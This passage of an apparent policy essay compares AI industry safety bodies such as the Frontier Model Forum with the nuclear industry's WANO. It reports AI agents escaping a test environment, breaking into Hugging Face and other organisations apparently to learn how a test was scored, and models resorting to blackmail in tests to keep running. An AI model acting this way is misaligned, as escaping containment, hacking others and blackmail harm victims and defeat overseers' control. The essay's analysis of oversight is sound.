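These experiments are fairly good evidence that blame can spread between AI systems, but weaker evidence that a developer would lose money. Participants read short stories and answered questions immediately, and Manoli and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted. Longoni and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. They compared parents' willingness to apply for family benefits from one state after a failure in another. Parents were less willing when both states used an algorithm than when both used a person. But those parents had only one state to apply to, whereas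 a dissatisfied customer can switch to another AI developer. Large companies can also test several models before buying one, so they need not rely on a general impression of AI.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. Agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a part of OpenAI's computer system that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive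 seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models had also entered a customer's account at the cloud company Modal.

Reports of break-ins by other developers' models soon followed. Anthropic revealed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations, according to Mousicos (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. In August, CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and in September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

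OpenAI's accident was good evidence that its rivals had the same problem, because the developers were testing similar abilities with similar methods. The valve failure at Three Mile Island was likewise evidence about other operators' plants.

This also makes 2026 a flawed natural experiment. Barnett and King could measure how a chemical accident affected companies that had nothing to do with it. If Anthropic or Google lost a customer in the autumn of 2026, the customer might have been reacting to OpenAI's break-in or to that company's own. OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions came only about a week apart.

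That week, the companies most visibly worried about new rules were those that make or use open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's escaped models were not open-weight, but many people feared that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can sometimes remove, would soon be able to do the same things. On 24 July a group of AI companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later. On 27 July dozens of companies announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

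Perrigo interprets both moves as an attempt to prevent a crackdown. If that is right, the moves are the clearest sign in 2026 of a spillover between AI developers, because companies that had no part in the accident feared sanctions that would also apply to them. But these companies also had commercial reasons to promote open-weight models, and a letter is evidence of their fears rather than of actual losses.

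### Who paid

OpenAI faced the most direct consequences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit named no other developer, although three other developers' models had also entered real organizations' systems.

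In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for wider AI rules, which could affect the whole industry. Unlike a court ruling that holds one company responsible for an accident, a new law normally covers every company that does the same kind of work.

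It is harder to tell what the accidents did to rivals' sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI early in June, largely because of its business customers, so a strong position in the autumn would not show that Anthropic had gained from OpenAI's trouble. A competitor did benefit in one small case, when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack because a closed model had refused to help. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the refusal to the safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face switched because of that refusal, not because it had lost trust in American models.

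Investors were still willing to fund at least one rival. On 19 November, three days after California filed its suit, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent above their initial price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

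We can learn almost nothing about the effect of the break-ins from that rise, because buyers and sellers already knew about them when the initial price was set. A better comparison is with Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion, which PitchBook (2026) analysed before the July accidents. By the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth more than $1.3 trillion, an increase of about a quarter even without the newly raised money.

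But investors had once expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). The break-ins could explain some of the difference, but so could a scandal at Nvidia, the industry's growing debts or the success of politicians who opposed data centres. An event study can't separate these causes, because Anthropic's shares had never traded before.

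Google, Microsoft and Meta have long share-price records, but they sell a great deal besides AI. If AI made up a tenth of a company's value and a rival's accident reduced that tenth by 2 per cent, the company's shares would fall by only 0.2 per cent.

The effect on public trust is also unclear. Gizmodo reported that politicians on both sides were increasingly campaigning against AI, and that Anthropic was preparing to list public hostility as a risk to investors. Much of that hostility was about data centres, so it threatens every developer that needs them, but it might have grown just as fast without the break-ins.

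### Reasons to expect a shared stake

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could suffer from "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", even if its own models do not cause the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). INPO has similarly said that the reputation of one affects the reputation of many. But companies have legal reasons to mention every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages, so the warning doesn't show that the company expected a large loss.

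Investors may also treat developers as a group. PitchBook predicted that bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect the other's valuation. It was writing mainly about profit margins, but investors could reason the same way about safety. If a break-in at OpenAI shows that agents are harder to control than people thought, selling agents is a riskier business for every developer.

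Customers who can't judge the technical differences may do the same. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, a guide for heads of corporate security, discusses OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents together. If a head of security keeps all AI agents away from the company's most important systems, every developer loses some business.

An accident at one AI developer probably harms the others most by prompting new rules. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to test all models above a certain level of ability before release. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and wanted open and closed models to undergo the same tests. Under such a rule, even a developer with an excellent safety record would have to wait for test results before releasing a model above that level.

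Waiting for permission to release a new model could be expensive for a developer. According to PitchBook's analysis, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation made sense only if its annual revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Developers are also spending heavily on data centres years before they can earn the money back. A developer that couldn't release a costly new model would be in a similar position to the American utilities with unfinished reactors after Chernobyl.

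### When a rival's accident pays

Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers sell to many of the same people and companies. If an accident drives customers away from one developer, the others may gain more from those customers than they lose through any new rules that follow the accident.

Suppose a developer has four rivals. After an accident, customers who bring in $10 billion of profit leave it, and the government introduces rules that cost each rival $2 billion. For each rival,

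*net gain = profit from new customers − cost of new rules*

If all the departing customers switch and divide equally among the rivals, each rival gains $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Each breaks even if a fifth of those customers give up AI instead, and loses money if more do.

These figures are for profit, and a company has to sell much more than $2 billion of services to make $2 billion in profit. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its service. At that rate, a rival would need about $4.5 billion in extra sales to cover the cost of the rules.

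A catastrophe would change the result, because a rival can't win more business than the failed developer had. If that developer's whole profit were $20 billion, its collapse would bring each rival at most $5 billion on average, while the public reaction could lead to much more expensive rules, or even a ban. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, and all the figures are invented.

| | Profit each rival wins | Cost of new rules | Net gain |
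|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident, all customers switch | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Smaller accident, 40% of customers give up AI | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Catastrophe, all customers switch | 5 | 8 | −3 |

By the figures in the first and last rows, a developer would gain overall from its rivals' accidents if smaller accidents were more than six times as common as catastrophes. Unlike the 100 nuclear operators in the earlier example, it would then lose money by making its rivals safer, even if the help cost nothing.

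Rivals are also unlikely to share the gains equally. If one of them won half of the $10 billion after the smaller accident, it would gain $3 billion, while the other three would lose about $0.3 billion each. The strongest competitor could therefore have the least interest in preventing its rivals' accidents, even though a safety association would need its money and expertise most.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026, although not an accident, shows how the same event could bring a rival a customer and also reduce its freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which gave other developers a chance to win its business. In the same article, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research that might make OpenAI more hesitant to release models.

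### Selling safety

A careful developer can also try to profit from its safety record. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand. If buyers believe that one company is safer, an accident at another makes the safer company more attractive. The experiment in which people learned that algorithms had little in common suggests that this strategy could work.

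The events of 2026 made the claim harder to defend. Anthropic had to disclose break-ins by its own models soon after OpenAI did, and customers may be more disappointed when a company that advertises safety fails. An outside inspector could help buyers see which developers are safer, but a safer developer would then have less reason to fear for the industry's reputation. Good public information about each company could encourage them all to be careful but give them less reason to help one another.

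### Can governments phase out AI?

Even a strong public reaction might not threaten AI as it threatened nuclear power. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. A country that closes its reactors can burn more gas or import electricity, but no single product could replace AI in software, medical research and customer service. People can also easily copy and modify models that are already public.

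Horowitz and Kahn were arguing against treating AI like nuclear weapons, which is a different comparison from the one with power companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that critics often raise this difference. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it may show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

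The difference makes a complete ban on AI much less likely than a nuclear phase-out, but frontier developers could suffer badly even if people went on using AI. A government could allow every existing model and delay the next ones, or forbid agents to act without a person's approval. Companies that had bought AI to answer customers' questions might hardly notice, but either rule would hurt a developer whose value depended on selling much more capable agents, along with its investors.

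### Accidents and misuse

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident in that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Misuse, by contrast, is when someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example to steal data or design a weapon.

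Blame for misuse may spread less widely among developers, because the public can also blame the criminal. Longoni and colleagues expected a scandal to spread less when people attribute it to a human decision, and their comparison of algorithms, people and brands fits that expectation. But they did not test a case in which a person used an AI system to do harm.

Misuse also connects developers because a criminal turned away by one can try another. Accidents do not connect them in this way, since better safeguards make a developer's own agents less likely to escape without making other developers' agents more likely to. If the weakest safeguards on the market determine what criminals can do, careful developers have a strong reason to want careless ones to improve, at least if they expect a disaster to bring new rules for everyone.

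Measures to prevent misuse can also make accidents harder to deal with. Developers made their models refuse many requests about hacking to prevent misuse, and these refusals got in the way when Hugging Face needed help with an accident. A joint safety programme that judged its members only by how often their models refused dangerous requests could leave the victims of the next accident worse off.

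### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The July letter suggests that open-weight developers are exposed to accidents at closed ones. They could do less than a nuclear operator to protect themselves, because they don't control how people use their models after release. In this they resemble a reactor designer, such as Babcock and Wilcox, more than an operator. But a reactor designer can contact the few companies that bought its reactors, while an open-weight developer can't trace every copy of its model and so can't make sure that all of them are fixed.

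Misuse of open-weight models could also harm closed developers. If a criminal used an open-weight model in a major attack, the government might impose tests or limits on all powerful models, as Amodei had already proposed. But if the government restricted only open-weight models, closed developers could gain, since some users would have to switch to closed models. That may make closed developers less willing to defend open-weight models after such an attack, although OpenAI and Google signed the letter in July.

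Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers face a different mix of risks. Perrigo cites an Axios report of 20 July that the US government was considering a ban on the top Chinese models. Their developers would lose American customers under a ban. A serious accident in the United States might make a ban more likely, but American concern about China could also lead to one without any accident.

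But Chinese developers would keep their home market, and they would have time to catch up if new rules slowed American companies. In July, people generally thought open-weight models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. A six-month delay in the United States could therefore be worth more to a Chinese developer than the American customers it lost. Its stake in American safety would be much larger if the Chinese government also tightened its rules after an American accident.

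## How AI industry forums compare with WANO

Even if AI developers lose from each other's accidents, they need a way to find each other's weaknesses and a reason to fix them. WANO's members let visiting engineers review their plants. An American operator that ignores its reviewers also faces pressure from other chief executives, its insurer and the NRC. AI developers have built much less than this, though they only started in 2023.

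### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It develops safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information. The forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. In that respect it is closer to INPO than to the Center for Offshore Safety, which the oil industry's main lobbying organization set up and ran.

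The Frontier Model Forum is a small organization. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal fees, the 2025 revenue would come to $500,000 each. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. One grant helped produce 322 questions that test whether a model could guide someone through practical problems in a virus laboratory.

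Each member of the Forum has one seat on its board. At least four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy. WANO's board includes the heads of nuclear operators, who can order changes at their own plants. The Forum's board members can agree on a joint statement, but most of them probably can't order a research team to stop a test.

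To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models. It must also publish its guidelines for assessing their risks, have a safety process that could delay a release, and fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum asks applicants for evidence of all this, but its *Membership* does not mention anyone visiting to check it.

### What members tell each other

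In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, as *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports. It covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control.

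Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only for safety and security, for example to strengthen their own safeguards or design better tests. By February 2026 they had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. In May the Forum wrote that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*). It gave no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim, as they can't check most of WANO's work.

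WANO also began without inspections, but its members had promised to report every incident to each other, whereas the Forum's members choose what to share.

The agreement also suits misuse better than accidents. If someone finds a jailbreak for one company's model, the other companies can quickly test whether it works on theirs. An accident often involves a developer's own mistakes, such as OpenAI's slowness to notice that its agents had escaped in July 2026. A member could report the software flaw or the agents' hacking ability under the agreement, but it has no obvious place for reporting poor supervision, which WANO's reviewers regularly write about.

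The Forum staff's May paper recommends voluntary sharing of near misses too minor to report to the government, and mentions nuclear power as an industry to learn from. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. WANO makes the same argument for confidentiality, and it is probably stronger for AI developers because they also have to worry about helping a competitor.

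### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Six days after the Fukushima tsunami, WANO asked every operator to check its own plants. The Frontier Model Forum did nothing comparable in public after the July break-in. As of early September, its *Publications* page listed a paper on security for AI agents from early June and one on agents and biological tools from 31 July, but nothing about the incident.

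Members may have discussed the incident in private. But on 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, whose co-founder Greg Brockman said the company was still investigating. This shows that a private channel among six companies is of little use to the rest of the industry, including the victim, Hugging Face, which was not a member. It doesn't prove that the Forum's members were uninformed, because the executives may have worked elsewhere.

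The Forum's main publication since then is a scale, released in November, for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

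A common scale is useful because two companies might otherwise disagree about which jailbreak to fix first. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement, which had no statement from Meta. But the framework addresses misuse, so it would not have helped OpenAI keep its agents inside the test environment, because they got out without anyone jailbreaking them.

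### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The nearest thing to peer review between AI developers took place outside the Forum. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

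Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, helped with harmful requests or tried to avoid being shut down. It judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial scenarios where this could keep them running.

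OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's but did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more often. A company that tests only its own models might never notice that they balance refusals against false statements differently from everyone else's.

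The exercise was more open than WANO in one way, because each company let a competitor criticise its products in public. But it was much narrower, because the testers only sent questions and tasks to models already on sale. They did not visit each other's offices, interview staff or examine how the other company contained its agents. They might have discovered that a model was inclined to break rules, but not that agents could get out of a supposedly isolated test system.

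Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's rule against using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests and that he wanted more such collaboration. The companies had called the tests a pilot, but the Forum's list of publications shows no later round among its six members.

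### The Forum and WANO side by side

| | WANO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every commercial nuclear operator, including Russian and Chinese ones | Six American companies |
| Access to operations | Two-week visits to plants, and reviews of head offices | No visits; members choose what to disclose |
| Protection for candour | Confidential reports, with a duty to share incidents | Confidential sharing, but no duty to share |
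| Pressure on members | A rating, a follow-up visit and the opinion of other operators | No published penalty |
| Regulator | A national agency that can close the plant | No American agency that licenses models |

The Forum is only three years old, but WANO had nearly all the world's operators as members from the start.

### Rivals outside the Forum

The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The best Chinese models were only months behind the leaders in July 2026, so several Chinese developers would probably meet the Forum's capability requirement, though they might not meet its safety requirements or want to join.

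American members have instead used the Forum to protect themselves from Chinese companies. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post about geopolitical risk, says, crediting Bloomberg, that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. The Forum had published a paper on the subject in February. Preventing such distillation may have some safety benefits, because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the members' business.

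WANO's founders invited the operator of Chernobyl to join. They had less to fear from sharing information than AI developers do, since a Soviet ministry was not going to take an American utility's customers. Advice on maintaining a valve is also less useful to a hostile government than details of how to break a model's safeguards.

This is a good reason not to share everything the Forum handles, but some lessons are less risky to share. Suppose an American developer found that agents could escape through a common type of software server. It could tell a Chinese developer to disconnect such servers during tests, which would make an accident less likely without helping anyone build a better model.

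The industry is also divided within the United States. In July, Nvidia launched an alliance for open-source cyber defence whose 37 founders included Microsoft and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, Forkast reported.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to alert each other to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

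Without a deadline, an alert can come too late to be useful. Even the long delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach would not clearly have broken a promise with no time limit.

### What a visiting team would examine

A WANO-style review team at an AI developer could learn a lot without seeing how the company trains its models. The team might have a dozen engineers from other developers and spend two weeks watching people work, as reviewers do at a nuclear plant. The table gives examples of what the team could do.

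| Subject | What the reviewers could do |
|---|---|
| Containment | Ask staff to show that an agent under test cannot reach the internet |
| Monitoring | Stage a harmless escape and time how long staff take to notice |
| Theft of models | Check who can copy a model's weights and whether each of them needs to |
| Release decisions | Follow a safety objection from the person who raised it to the person who settled it |
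| Earlier warnings | Find out what the company changed after the break-in at Hugging Face |

Suppose a reviewer notices that one test computer can connect to a server for downloading software. Asked why this matters, the reviewer explains that an agent could use the server to escape the test environment. The team then checks ten computers and finds the same connection on four of them. Engineers had opened the connections to finish urgent work, and nobody was responsible for closing them. The team would report that missing responsibility as its finding, because closing the four connections would not stop others from being left open later.

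A team also needs a standard to judge against. WANO's reviewers have a detailed description of an ideal plant, based on decades of experience with fairly similar reactors. The Forum has published technical reports on testing models and reducing their risks, which could be a starting point. But engineers know much less about what a well-run AI laboratory looks like, and that may change with each generation of models.

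For the same reason, reviews every four years would be far too infrequent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as management at regular intervals, checking again after a major release or incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically.

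### Trade secrets, competition law and security

An engineer from Google who spent two weeks at OpenAI would learn things useful to Google, even without copying any files. Nuclear operators rarely had this problem because they had regional monopolies.

Reviewers could avoid seeing some secrets by reviewing only containment and monitoring. When they do need sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues propose showing it to only part of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to hand over, though the reviewers would have to trust the summary. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems.

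Competition law is a harder problem for penalties than for inspections. The Forum limits what members may share and how they may use it, and says its procedures comply with antitrust law. But if developers agreed to delay any model that failed a review, they would be jointly deciding what a competitor could sell. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in making this accusation, but large companies could write rules that only they can afford to follow.

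A government agency could approve the rules and supervise the body that enforces them. Each company could also separately promise a regulator that it will follow a review's recommendations, so that competitors do not have to punish each other.

A leaked review could also do more damage than the leak from Laguna Verde. Those 200 pages embarrassed the plant's owner, but a list of ways out of a developer's test system, or of employees who can copy its best model, would help spies and criminals. The team could leave such details on the host's computers and take away only the general lesson. It could also wait for the host to fix the most dangerous faults before writing about them.

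### Peers or independent auditors

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) makes the most direct case for learning from older industries. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and concludes that voluntary bodies can apply the companies' own expertise and money to AI safety. Of its seven recommendations, five are for industry bodies such as the Forum and two are for national regulators. It is right to include regulators, because INPO has depended heavily on the NRC.

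Brundage and colleagues would prefer independent auditors, rather than peers, to review AI companies. The auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. That advice came six months before the July break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

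The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they deserve. Level 1 matches the best audits done today. At Level 2, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 soon for the most advanced. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

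One proposal would require people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, to wait before starting. Most members of a WANO team are serving engineers from other companies, and this rule would exclude their counterparts in AI. The auditors would have less reason to pass secrets to a competitor, but they might know less about the newest systems. The industry would also lose one of the main benefits of peer review, because reviewers could no longer take good ideas back to their own companies.

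Auditors have their own weakness if the company they inspect pays them, because they could lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a new body to supervise the auditors. They also want research into other ways to pay them.

An AI developer's auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. A careful developer could therefore get public credit for a good result, which WANO's members can't easily do.

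Auditors seem better suited than peers to inspecting an AI company's most secret work. Peer review depends on hosts losing nothing when visitors learn how they operate, and few AI companies are in that position. Peers could still exchange warnings and reports of near misses. INPO's teams, which combine permanent staff with engineers on loan, suggest a possible compromise. Permanent inspectors could see everything, while engineers from competitors would see only what they needed to judge a particular safeguard.

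### Promises to the White House

AI companies have already made one set of promises that outsiders could try to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

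Researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13 per cent.

The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 per cent on the three questions, or about 8 of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies earned no points. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were all members of the Forum.

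The Forum's six members also had the six highest scores overall, each at least 60 per cent, whereas members of Responsible Care did no better than other chemical companies. But the Forum's members might have scored just as well without it, because it admits only companies that publish their safety guidelines, and most of its members are large companies with staff to write such documents.

The study also measured what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that guarded its model weights perfectly but said nothing about it would score zero, and some may have kept quiet for good security reasons. A low score therefore means that the public can't tell whether a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. That is still a problem, because the White House had not arranged for anyone to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be precise,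 suit each company's business and include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report six months later.

### Who could make a developer act

Suppose skipping a safety check lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $500 million. If inspectors would catch half of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The Forum has no penalty close to that size. A company that left would lose other members' warnings but would no longer have to pay the membership fee.

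Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments and insurers could put stronger pressure on developers. Governments could buy AI only from developers that had passed an audit, and could require their suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI. An insurer that charged careless developers more would have the same kind of influence over them as NEIL has over American nuclear plants. This would work best if the insurer could see the audits.

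Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now planning a stronger body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization to test the most powerful models before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. By September, the three companies were working on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

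The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies have not said how it would enforce them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li (李) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the planners have not decided whether the body should test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this testing, though some of the planners doubt that it has enough resources. The planners expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round.

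FINRA's power comes largely from the law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. Li reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

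A voluntary body would therefore have little federal power behind it. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes", so a careless developer may not expect much trouble from the federal government.

New York State's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, sets penalties of $1 million or more for violations and creates an office to assess models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*. A fine of that size would be small for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but the reports would give a regulator information that the Frontier Model Forum does not collect. The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop.

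California could go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and a power to order emergency shutdowns. If these proposals became law, an AI developer that ignored its reviewers would risk a forced shutdown like the one at Peach Bottom.
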